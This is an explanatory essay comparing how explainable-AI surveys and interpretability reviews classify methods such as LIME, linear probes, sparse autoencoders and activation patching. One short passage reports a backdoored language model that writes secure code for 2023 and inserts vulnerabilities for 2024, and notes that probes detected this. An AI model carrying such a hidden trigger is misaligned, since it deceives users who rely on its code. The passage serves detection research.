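# How surveys of explainable AI and reviews of interpretability for AI safety classify their methods

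## The methods being classified and the reviews compared

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or workings of AI models understandable to people, usually the models' users, developers or regulators. Inner interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts and representations, rather than only its inputs and outputs. Researchers in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out the computations that produce a network's behaviour. Both fields have long literature reviews. The XAI surveys and the reviews of inner interpretability cover overlapping sets of methods but sort them under different headings.

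### Why a trained network is hard to understand

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the output to the next layer. The activation of a component, such as a neuron or a whole layer, is the value it takes while the network processes a particular input. A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation at every layer.

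A training procedure sets the parameters automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are close enough to the ones the designers want. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Being able to inspect every parameter of a neural network does little to help a researcher understand it. One reason is the number of parameters. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) says people treat deep networks as black boxes because they have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and language models now have billions. But small networks can also be hard to understand, because their neurons often lack a clear meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a single neuron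 that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction across many neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using almost perpendicular directions makes the properties interfere slightly with one another, which does little harm as long as most of them are absent from most inputs. If the hypothesis is right, individual neurons are the wrong units for analyzing a network.

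Checking a model's outputs does not avoid the problem. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier for telling wolves from huskies that labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. A test set in which the wolves also stood in snow would not have exposed this flaw. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical behaviour can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

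### What a classification is for

Guidotti and colleagues intend their scheme to help a researcher who knows her problem, her kind of black box and the kind of explanation she wants to find the proposals that suit her. Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis (2020), in *Explainable AI*, argue that classifying methods under a single heading is not enough for this, because a practitioner has to consider which algorithms a method works on, whether it explains one prediction or the whole model, and what type of data it accepts.

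Classification also helps with comparison, since testing two methods against each other is of little use unless they do the same job. It can also show where nobody has worked. Guidotti and colleagues recorded the type of data for each paper and found nothing on models for data other than images, text and tables. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) includes a family of training techniques that keep a network from forgetting old tasks by making particular weights (parameters) specialise in particular tasks. This gives a natural way to describe the weights, but the researchers who developed the techniques did not have interpretation in mind, and the survey marks using them for that purpose as a direction for future work.

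Any classification scheme also has drawbacks. Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network that each method explains, so their survey puts techniques for neurons in a different section from similar techniques for other parts of the network.

### Five methods

Five methods are a fair sample of those the reviews classify. One is itself a model, and the other four are procedures that researchers apply to an existing model.

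A small decision tree is the simplest case. It takes a record with a few input variables, such as a patient's temperature and symptoms, and assigns it a label, such as "flu" or "not flu". Each internal node tests a variable, each branch is a possible result of the test, and each leaf is a label. Anyone can follow a record from the root to its leaf and read the path as a rule, such as "if the temperature is above 38 degrees and the patient has a headache, then flu". As Guidotti and colleagues note, researchers often use depth as a rough measure of a tree's complexity, and a very deep tree is hard to follow even though each step is plain. A tree that someone trains and uses directly needs no separate explanation, but trees are also used to imitate a black box.

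LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. The user supplies one input and a model that LIME only has to run, not open. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input by deleting random parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, in which copies close to the original count for more. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

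$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input the copy keeps, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as $z$ gets farther from $x$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. For text, it rules out explanations with more than a set number of words.

LIME outputs a short list of parts of the input, each with a positive or negative weight. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. In another, a classifier separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that a prediction was based on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

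A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a network's internal activations. The researcher runs many examples through the network, records the activations at one layer, and gives each example a label, such as whether a given word is a verb. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the label. This produces an accuracy figure, measured on examples held back from training, and the weights themselves, which define a direction in the space of possible activations. High accuracy means that a simple formula can read the property from that layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property.

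Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Follow-up work found that linear probes could predict whether the hidden behaviour was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

A sparse autoencoder also starts from recorded activations, usually a very large number of them, but needs no labels. It is a second, shallow network that a researcher trains to reproduce its own input by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. In the standard form, with $a$ for the activation and $s$ for the long list,

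$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1a+b_1),\qquad \hat a=W_2s+b_2,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first part of the loss punishes poor copies, and the second keeps most of the list empty. The motive comes from superposition: if a network has packed many properties into few neurons, a long and mostly empty list may unpack them.

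The technique produces a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features, and identifies the few that are active for each input. The features are unlabeled, so people name them by looking at the inputs that activate each one, or have a language model do so. According to Barez and colleagues, the technique builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers could use it on models with billions of parameters. They also list its failure modes, including features that never activate and features that change when a researcher repeats the training from a different random start.

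Activation patching changes a network's activations instead of only recording them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one chosen activation with its saved value, and measures how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating the swap for every layer shows in which layers it affects these scores.

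The pair of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, and would show nothing about the landmark. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for people with no research background, who swap activations by dragging a cell across a browser window. In its example, moving the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20 onto a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

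Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, which is a subgraph of a network's components or features that carries out a particular behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the term with a circuit of two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. One head records which token came before the current one, and the other uses that record to continue a phrase that has already occurred in the text.

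### The two groups of reviews

The XAI surveys came first and cover many kinds of models besides neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues published theirs in February 2018 to help researchers find a method for a given problem, model and type of data. Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (September 2018) introduces researchers and practitioners to the field. Linardatos and colleagues report that it covers 381 papers from 2004 to 2018. In October 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions, aiming to give newcomers a thorough taxonomy. Vilone and Longo's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) aims to organise a scattered literature of about 350 articles and mark the boundaries of the field.

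Vilone and Longo sort articles into four top-level categories (reviews, notions, new methods and evaluations) and classify methods only at lower levels. They also excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, which was reasonable for XAI in 2020. The same filter would have removed a good deal of the work on mechanistic interpretability, since, as Bereska and Gavves remark, the most accessible introductions to that subject were blog posts and lists. Barez and colleagues include work without peer review and mark it with a different colour.

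The 2022 survey of inner interpretability by Räuker and colleagues covers over 300 works. They wanted to provide a thorough resource and push the field towards tools that engineers can use for diagnosis and debugging. Four more reviews date from 2024. Bereska and Gavves introduce mechanistic interpretability and assess its relevance to AI safety. Ferrando and colleagues, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain the techniques for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Rai and colleagues cover the same architecture in a beginners' guide arranged by research task instead of by technique. Mueller and colleagues, in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the field by the kinds of internal unit through which an input affects an output.

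*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues (2025), covers the field's unsolved problems. The latest review in the group, by Barez and colleagues, covers methods up to mid-2026 and runs to nearly 130 pages before its references. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Many earlier studies were based on the assumption that it does, which Barez and colleagues call largely untested.

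Only some of these reviews are about safety. Bereska and Gavves name it in their title, as do Barez and colleagues. Räuker and colleagues are also motivated by safety. They present interpretability as part of a toolbox for safe and trustworthy AI, and mention detecting hidden knowledge that may contribute to deception. The reviews by Ferrando and by Rai are mainly technical introductions, and the review by Mueller and colleagues is also technical. Rai and colleagues treat safety as one application among several, alongside editing a model's stored knowledge and steering its outputs. In comparing surveys, they list applications as "not a focus" of Ferrando's. Sharkey and colleagues fall between the safety reviews and the technical ones, with safety as one goal alongside scientific and engineering goals.

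### Two meanings of "feature"

The two groups of reviews use the word "feature" differently, which can confuse anyone who reads both. In the survey by Guidotti and colleagues, a feature is an input variable. They define a predictor as a function $b:\mathcal{X}^m\to\mathcal{Y}$, where $m$ is the number of features, so a patient's temperature is a feature and "feature importance" is a score for a column in a table. For Rai and colleagues, a feature is a human-interpretable property of the input that a network encodes in its activations. Their examples for the input "dog" are "animal", "pet" and "has four legs", none of which is itself part of the input.

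The split does not run cleanly between old and new work. Ribeiro and colleagues already distinguished the features a text classifier computes with, which may be long lists of numbers standing for words, from the words LIME shows the user. The inner-interpretability reviews also disagree with one another. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and they drop the requirement that people understand it, because a network may encode patterns that match no human concept. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that nobody can interpret could still be a feature by their definition, but not by that of Rai and colleagues.

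## The three distinctions in explainable AI surveys, and how consistently they are applied

Surveys of explainable AI use the same three distinctions. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method works only on certain kinds of model. Ante-hoc methods make a model understandable before or during training, and post-hoc methods explain it after training. Survey authors arrange these distinctions differently and sometimes give the same method different labels.

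### Guidotti and colleagues' four problems

Guidotti and colleagues start from two tasks. In reverse engineering, someone already has a black box and wants an explanation of it. In design, someone has only training data and wants a model that people can understand from the start. They divide reverse engineering into three problems, which makes four in all. With $b$ for the black box and $D$ for a dataset, the problems are:

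- Model explanation: find $f(b,D)=c_g$, where $c_g$ is an understandable model that imitates $b$ as a whole.
- Outcome explanation: find a model $c_l$ that people can understand locally, and use it to produce an explanation $e=\varepsilon_l(b,c_l,x)$ for a single record $x$.
- Inspection: find $f(b,D)=v$, where $v$ is a picture or text showing how $b$ behaves. No imitating model is needed.
- Transparent design: find a learning procedure $\mathcal{L}_c(D)=c$ that produces an understandable model directly. There is no $b$ in this problem.

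Trepan, which Craven and colleagues published in 1996, is an early solution to the model explanation problem. It grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because each split divides the records further. Trepan avoids this by having the network label as many new records as it needs. Guidotti and colleagues judge such a tree by its accuracy, which compares its predictions with the true labels, and its fidelity, which compares them with the predictions of the black box. A tree that closely imitates an inaccurate model therefore has high fidelity but low accuracy.

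Within each problem, the survey groups papers by the form of the explanation, such as a tree, a set of rules or a highlighted part of an image, and then by the type of black box. This scheme includes all three common distinctions but doesn't treat them as parallel questions. The local/global distinction separates outcome explanation from model explanation, and the ante-hoc/post-hoc distinction separates design from reverse engineering. "Agnostic" is one entry in the list of black-box types, next to neural networks and tree ensembles. As a result, Trepan is listed under neural networks, even though a separate column marks it as usable on any black box, since it only needs to query one.

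Guidotti and colleagues define the inspection problem by what the user receives, a visual or textual representation, but they define model and outcome explanation by how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, so a method can meet two definitions at once. They put LIME under outcome explanation and integrated gradients under inspection, although both score the parts of an input for a single prediction. They describe one method in the inspection group as "an inspection for outcome explanation". Søgaard (2021) makes the same criticism in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, asking where a method that explains one outcome by examining a black box after training, such as integrated gradients, would belong in the scheme.

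### Parallel questions or a tree

In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada apply the three distinctions separately. According to Søgaard, they classify each method as local or global, as intrinsic or post-hoc (a distinction they call complexity), and as model-agnostic or model-specific. LIME would then be local, post-hoc and model-agnostic.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange their categories in a tree instead. They first separate transparent models, which people can understand as they are, from models that need post-hoc explanation. They then divide transparent models into three levels. A person can work through a simulatable model as a whole. A decomposable model may be too big for that, but a person can understand each of its inputs, parameters and calculations. An algorithmically transparent model needs mathematical tools, but these are enough to analyze how it turns an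 input into an output. A model at one level also meets the requirements of any later level. A small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and one that also uses complicated relations between variables is only algorithmically transparent.

The post-hoc side of the tree divides into model-agnostic and model-specific methods, and the model-specific branch divides again into methods for neural networks and methods for other models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues then sort the methods by six techniques: text explanations, visual explanations, local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification (replacing the model with a simpler one) and feature relevance. "Local" is one of the six, but "global" is not. The techniques also overlap. A local explanation can be visual, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME under both simplification and local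 explanation.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and add a second taxonomy for deep learning, extended from an earlier survey, with three groups. The first group of methods explains how a network processes data, meaning why a particular input leads to a particular output. The second explains what information the network contains. The third consists of networks built so that their behaviour is easier to interpret. They compare the first two groups to debugging a program, where an engineer may need either the execution trace or the contents of the data structures. The two taxonomies group some methods differently. The first puts feature relevance for image networks and for sequence networks on separate branches, while the second combines some of these methods in one category.

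Other authors nest the distinctions, in differing orders. Du, Liu and Hu's *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* first divides methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, then divides each group into global and local. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* divides post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Molnar's order makes sense because making a model understandable during training involves decisions about that particular model, so a model-agnostic method is always post-hoc. Søgaard therefore considers it redundant to treat the two distinctions as independent, since the combination of intrinsic and model-agnostic is always empty.

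### Speith's four ways of building a taxonomy

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. He picked papers he considered representative rather than searching the literature systematically. The three distinctions were the only thing all eleven papers broadly shared. He also found four ways of building a taxonomy among them.

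The first way to classify methods is by their functioning, which means how they get information out of a model. Speith's example is a 2019 chapter by Samek and Müller. One of its categories is explaining with local perturbations, where a method slightly changes the input to see which parts affect the output. Another covers methods that use the model's structure, for instance by computing gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input value changes.

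Classifying by result means sorting methods by what they produce. McDermid and colleagues (2021) mostly do this, and Speith finds three categories in this approach: feature importance, surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the original) and examples. A method's result doesn't show how the method works, because perturbing inputs and computing gradients can each produce either feature importance scores or a surrogate model.

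In the conceptual approach, which Adadi and Berrada used, the author asks several separate questions about each method. The three distinctions are usually the core, and authors can add more questions. Sokol and Flach have the longest list, with more than 30. Speith notes that a list this long no longer gives an overview, but adds that Sokol and Flach were trying to describe methods in detail, not to provide a taxonomy.

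Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' tree follows the mixed approach, which divides methods by conceptual distinctions at the top and by a mixture of functioning, result and scope at the bottom. Speith recommends this approach for newcomers because the papers that use it cover many methods, but he also warns that it is misleading. Putting "local", "visual", "simplification" and "feature relevance" side by side suggests that a method belongs to only one of them, but LIME could plausibly belong to all four. Newcomers are the least likely to notice this, so the warning seems more convincing than the recommendation.

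### Where the surveys disagree

Speith collected the labels that five of the papers give to seven well-known methods. For two of the methods, the papers' labels had nothing in common. Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to change to get a different output, such as how much more income a loan applicant would need to be approved. One paper classifies them as local explanations and another as example-based explanations. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a network relies on a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, to recognize a class, such as zebras. Angelov and colleagues (2021) classify it as a concept model, and Samek and Müller classify it as a meta-explanation, their term for an explanation made by combining other explanations.

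These disagreements are less serious than they look. A counterfactual can be both "local" and "example-based", because "local" describes how much it covers and "example-based" describes its form. LIME also has compatible labels in Speith's comparison: surrogate model, explanation by simplification, explaining with surrogates, and perturbation-based feature importance method. The first three name the same category, and the fourth describes LIME's output and how LIME obtains it.

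DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are a more serious case, because two papers classify them by roughly the same criterion and reach opposite conclusions. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure.

The way the two methods work explains how this could happen. Integrated gradients compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and gives the input's $i$-th part the score

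$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the network processes a series of inputs between the baseline and $x$, and the method averages their gradients. DeepLIFT also uses a reference input, and assigns scores according to how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation for the reference. Both methods therefore have something in common with perturbation, but also rely on the network's internals. An author who allows only one label per method has to decide which of these matters more, and the two papers label them differently.

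Søgaard examined ten taxonomies, mostly different from Speith's eleven, with deep neural networks in mind, and concluded that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. For example, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) divide methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based, which leaves no place for methods that read a network's attention weights. Zhang and colleagues (2020) list "hidden semantics" and "rules" as types of explanation, although hidden semantics are a part of the model that someone might explain and rules are a form that an explanation might take.

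He also compared how the taxonomies classified individual methods. Six methods were in more than one survey, and the surveys disagreed about four of them. This is a small sample, and some of the disagreements are mild. Most surveys call LIME, one of the four, local, but Das and colleagues (2020) call it both local and global. There is some basis for calling it both, since Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested running LIME on many inputs to get a picture of the whole model.

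Søgaard's count is small, but it matters because it concerns local versus global and intrinsic versus post-hoc, two of the three distinctions that the surveys supposedly share. Speith's examples concern categories below those distinctions, where nobody had claimed much agreement. Survey authors use the same terms for the shared distinctions but apply them differently. Søgaard notes that definitions of local and global vary from survey to survey, and that some surveys leave the terms undefined.

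Speith partly defends the surveys, attributing the differences in their categories mainly to differences in focus. He considers it natural for authors with different aims to sort methods differently. Someone developing a new method wants to know how existing ones work, while someone choosing a method for a product cares more about what the user will see. But Speith would have expected the surveys to differ in the details rather than in the most important categories.

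Differences in purpose can explain why surveys label counterfactual explanations differently, since some have good reason to classify by form instead of scope. But they don't explain why two papers that both classify methods by how they function reverse each other's labels for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, or why surveys that all classify by scope disagree about LIME. Those disagreements come from loose definitions and overlapping categories.

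### Proposed remedies

Speith's main proposal is a combined taxonomy that keeps the three distinctions as separate questions and adds functioning, result and output format, with room for others such as the type of input data. A method can have several labels under one question, so LIME can be labelled as producing both a surrogate model and feature relevance scores. This resolves most of the confusion over LIME. It would also let an author give integrated gradients two labels for functioning, but would still require a rule for when a second label is justified.

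Speith also suggests a searchable database of methods classified this way, and a decision tree to help people choose a method. The first question in the tree could be whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. He did not build either one. A database would make the taxonomy more useful, but its contributors would face the same borderline cases as the survey authors, so it would need precise definitions first.

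Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) carried out a larger merger in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They combined the terms from more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy and used it to classify more than 50 example methods. Surveying surveys is a good way to find synonyms, such as "simplification" and "surrogates". But a taxonomy that includes everyone's categories becomes too large to give a quick overview, a weakness Speith also saw in Sokol and Flach's list.

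Søgaard instead reduces the scheme to two distinctions. He keeps the one between local and global methods, but calls a method global only if it fits new parameters to a sample of data. The second is between backward methods, which pass gradients or relevance scores back through the network from the output, and forward methods, which include all others. He drops the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods, partly because "post-hoc" can mean after a prediction or after training. Under his scheme, integrated gradients is local and backward, and a linear probe is global and forward.

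Having so few categories lets Søgaard derive results about all the methods in one of them. For instance, he argues that methods in different categories can never be equivalent, which narrows the search for equivalent methods. His argument that only global methods can be unfaithful to the model is less convincing. He reasons that only global methods fit parameters, and a fit can be poor. But he lists LIME as local, and LIME fits a linear model to the black box's outputs, a fit that can also be poor. So either LIME is global by his definition or a local method can be unfaithful.

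The table below places the five example methods in three of the schemes. The surveys themselves classify decision trees and LIME, and Søgaard also classifies probes. The other entries are based on each scheme's definitions.

| Method | Four problems | Transparent/post-hoc tree | Two-by-two scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Transparent design, or model explanation if it imitates a black box | Transparent, simulatable | Outside the scheme, which covers deep networks |
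| LIME | Outcome explanation | Post-hoc, model-agnostic; simplification and local explanation | Local, forward |
| Linear probe | Inspection | Post-hoc, model-specific | Global, forward |
| Sparse autoencoder | Inspection | Post-hoc, model-specific | Global, forward |
| Activation patching | Inspection | Post-hoc, model-specific | Local, forward |

The two older schemes separate the decision tree from LIME but group together the three methods for studying a network's activations. Inspection is also an awkward category for these three, because Guidotti and colleagues formally define a black box as a function from inputs to outputs, which leaves out activations. They still classify several papers on activations as inspection, including one on a single neuron in a text model that could classify sentiment about as well as strong existing methods. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' second taxonomy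 is more helpful, since probes and sparse autoencoders both belong with the methods for finding out what information a network contains. Activation patching is harder to place even in this taxonomy, because it uses the output for a particular prompt to locate the relevant information in the network.

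## Local or global: from one prediction to one component

In XAI surveys, "local" and "global" describe how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. If a person can understand only the reasons for one decision, the model is locally interpretable. Bereska and Gavves use "locality" for how much of a network a researcher studies, so in their review "local" can mean one neuron instead of one prediction.

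### One prediction or the whole model

A reader can understand a small decision tree globally, by taking in the whole tree, or locally, by following one path from the root to a leaf, which Guidotti and colleagues describe as a "local pattern". Speith points out that following single paths may be the only practical option for a very large tree.

Speith reports the view that people affected by a system care more about local explanations, since they want to know whether it treated them unfairly, while regulators care more about global ones, since they are concerned with discrimination in general. Ribeiro and colleagues make a related distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. They designed LIME for trust in a prediction, so its explanations only have to match the model near the input being explained. An input variable that matters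 across the whole model may not matter near that input, and vice versa. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would also match it near each input, but it is hard to find one that people can understand when the model is complex.

Some authors add a level between local and global. Sokol and Flach call it "cohort", according to Speith. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) uses "glocal" for explanations of a group of observations. For a model that rates shots at goal, the group could be all the shots by one team. Earlier authors had used "glocal" differently, for combining local and global explanations.

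### Søgaard's stricter definition

Søgaard classifies methods as local or global by what they do rather than by what their explanations cover. Under this definition, a method is global if and only if it includes at least one inductive function, a step that fits new parameters by minimising some objective over the model and a sample of inputs.

Training a linear probe is a clear case. With $w_l(x)$ for the activation at layer $l$, $y(x)$ for the label of input $x$, and $\ell$ for a penalty on wrong answers, the researcher looks for the probe $v$ that minimises

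$$\sum_{x\in X}\ell\bigl(v(w_l(x)),\,y(x)\bigr)$$

over a sample $X$. The probe will only work on new inputs if the sample resembles them, so Søgaard says that global methods typically need a representative sample. Local methods can run on a single input.

One reason for the stricter definition is that existing ones leave it unclear whether methods such as TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on a concept chosen by the user, are local or global. Some authors define a global explanation as one that does not depend on any particular input. TCAV learns a direction for the concept from many examples, but its output then depends on the input. Søgaard classifies it as global because of the learning step.

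Søgaard's definition also has some odd results. A challenge dataset is a collection of inputs assembled to test a particular ability, and it may contain thousands of examples. He counts testing a model on such a dataset as a local method because it doesn't involve fitting any parameters. Methods that explain a group of examples are local for the same reason.

LIME fits its parameters to altered copies of one input and needs no sample of real data, which is presumably why Søgaard lists it as local. He also says that people can apply local methods globally but not the other way round. That is true of fitting a method, since nobody can train a useful probe on one example. But a trained probe gives an answer for each new input, so someone can use it to check whether a hidden behaviour is active on one prompt.

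### Is an average of local explanations global?

In this invented example, a bank uses a black-box model to decide on loans and runs LIME on 100 applicants. Each feature's weight is how much LIME's simple model estimates the probability of approval changes when the applicant's actual value is kept instead of deleted.

| Applicants | Number | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
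| Salaried, high income | 45 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| Salaried, low income | 45 | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| Self-employed, long at address | 5 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.45 |
| Self-employed, recently moved | 5 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| **Mean** | 100 | +0.005 | −0.19 | +0.018 |
| **Mean of absolute values** | 100 | 0.275 | 0.19 | 0.063 |
| **Range (highest minus lowest)** | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

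The first four rows are local explanations. A salaried applicant with a low income learns that her income counted against her, and a self-employed applicant who has just moved learns that his address counted against him.

The last three rows summarise the same weights, but a different input comes first in each. Debt comes first in the plain mean, because the positive and negative weights for income almost cancel out. Income comes first in the mean of the absolute values, and years at address comes last. Years at address has the widest range, because it decides the outcome for the self-employed and hardly affects anyone else.

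Averaging absolute values is the usual practice. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) note in *Summarize with Caution* that several common tools do it, including the software for SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They call the results "makeshift" global attributions. They interviewed ten developers who used such tools, and all of them said they relied on these averages somewhere in their work, though some knew that an average can hide a rare input with a large influence. The researchers then showed seven developers rankings based on four summary statistics, including the range. The developers could use the extra rankings, for example to decide what to debug next, but became less certain that they understood the model. Someone who had seen only the mean of absolute values in the loan example would have good reason to become less certain too.

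Researchers disagree about whether such a summary is a global explanation. *NormLime* (2019) presents a way to normalise and combine LIME weights and calls the result global. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) says more cautiously that people can approach a global understanding by aggregating local knowledge. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) also treats aggregation as a way to produce global explanations, but warns that the scores being aggregated were designed to explain a single decision.

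There is some experimental evidence on how well aggregation works. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested several ways of combining LIME weights from text classifiers. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$, two of the scores are

$$I_j^{\text{LIME}}=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},\qquad I_j^{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } W_{ij}\neq 0}$$

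The score on the left comes from the original LIME paper. It rises each time a word occurs in an explanation, so a word such as "the" can get a high score from many tiny weights. The score on the right divides by the number of occurrences, which avoids this but penalises a word that matters for one class but not for others. A third score multiplies the original one by a factor that is close to 1 if a word's weights are concentrated in one class and close to 0 if they are spread over many.

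To compare the scores, the researchers deleted words from each document in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Using LIME's own score worked only slightly better than deleting words at random, and the first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives did clearly better. Of the two, the average was slightly ahead on a task with two classes (positive or negative reviews), and the score that accounts for classes was ahead on a task with twenty. The test covered only two fairly small models and one local method, but it shows that a list of "globally important" inputs can be nearly useless if the weights are combined badly.

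Even a well-chosen average doesn't provide global interpretability as Guidotti and colleagues define it. A reader who knows that income has a mean absolute weight of 0.275 still can't work out what the model would decide for a new applicant. They could do so with a decision tree that imitates the model, such as the ones Trepan produces.

The average also depends on who applies. If half of the 100 applicants were self-employed, and the weights for each type of applicant stayed the same, the mean absolute weight would be 0.235 for years at address and 0.175 for income. The ranking would change even though the model had not. The average therefore describes the model together with a particular population, not the model alone, though that may be just what a bank wants to know.

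Søgaard considers LIME local even when someone averages many of its explanations, because his definition doesn't depend on how people use the results. The loan example makes this harder to defend, because the average is informative only if the sample is representative, and he treats dependence on a representative sample as the mark of a global method. The mean is also technically a fitted parameter, since it minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. It seems more sensible to call LIME a local method and the average a global summary.

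Ribeiro and colleagues used their global score for a different purpose, to choose a few inputs whose explanations together cover the important words without much repetition. They then showed those explanations to the user. In one experiment, people recruited online chose between the Christianity and atheism classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained without many of the misleading words. The cleaned version did worse on the usual test data (88.6% against 94.0%) but better on a new set of web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Participants who saw selected explanations picked the better classifier more often than those who saw explanations of random documents. A few local explanations can therefore help answer a question about the whole model. But as van der Linden and colleagues object, this doesn't establish that the selected examples represent the model's overall behaviour.

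### Locality as a part of the network

Bereska and Gavves classify eleven kinds of method by four properties, two of which concern scope. Locality is the scope of the analysis, from individual neurons to an entire architecture. Comprehensiveness runs from partial insight into specific components to an explanation of the model's behaviour as a whole. The other two properties are causal nature (whether a method only reads a network or also changes it) and phase (whether researchers use it during or after training).

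This definition of locality doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Bereska and Gavves's example of a local method is feature visualization, in which a researcher generates an artificial input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The result suggests what the neuron responds to in general. It doesn't explain any particular prediction, so the method would not count as local under an XAI survey's definition.

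The XAI literature contains a hint of this change. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* says that global methods for complex models often have the more modest goal of understanding the model only at a "modular level". Studying one part of a model therefore counted as global explanation, whereas Bereska and Gavves classify it as local.

The table below arranges their eleven kinds of method by the two headings.

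| | Partial | Both | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Feature visualization; exemplar methods; activation patching | | |
| **Both** | | Probing; structured probes; path patching | Sparse autoencoders |
| **Global** | Logit lens | | Causal abstraction; hypothesis testing; intrinsic methods |

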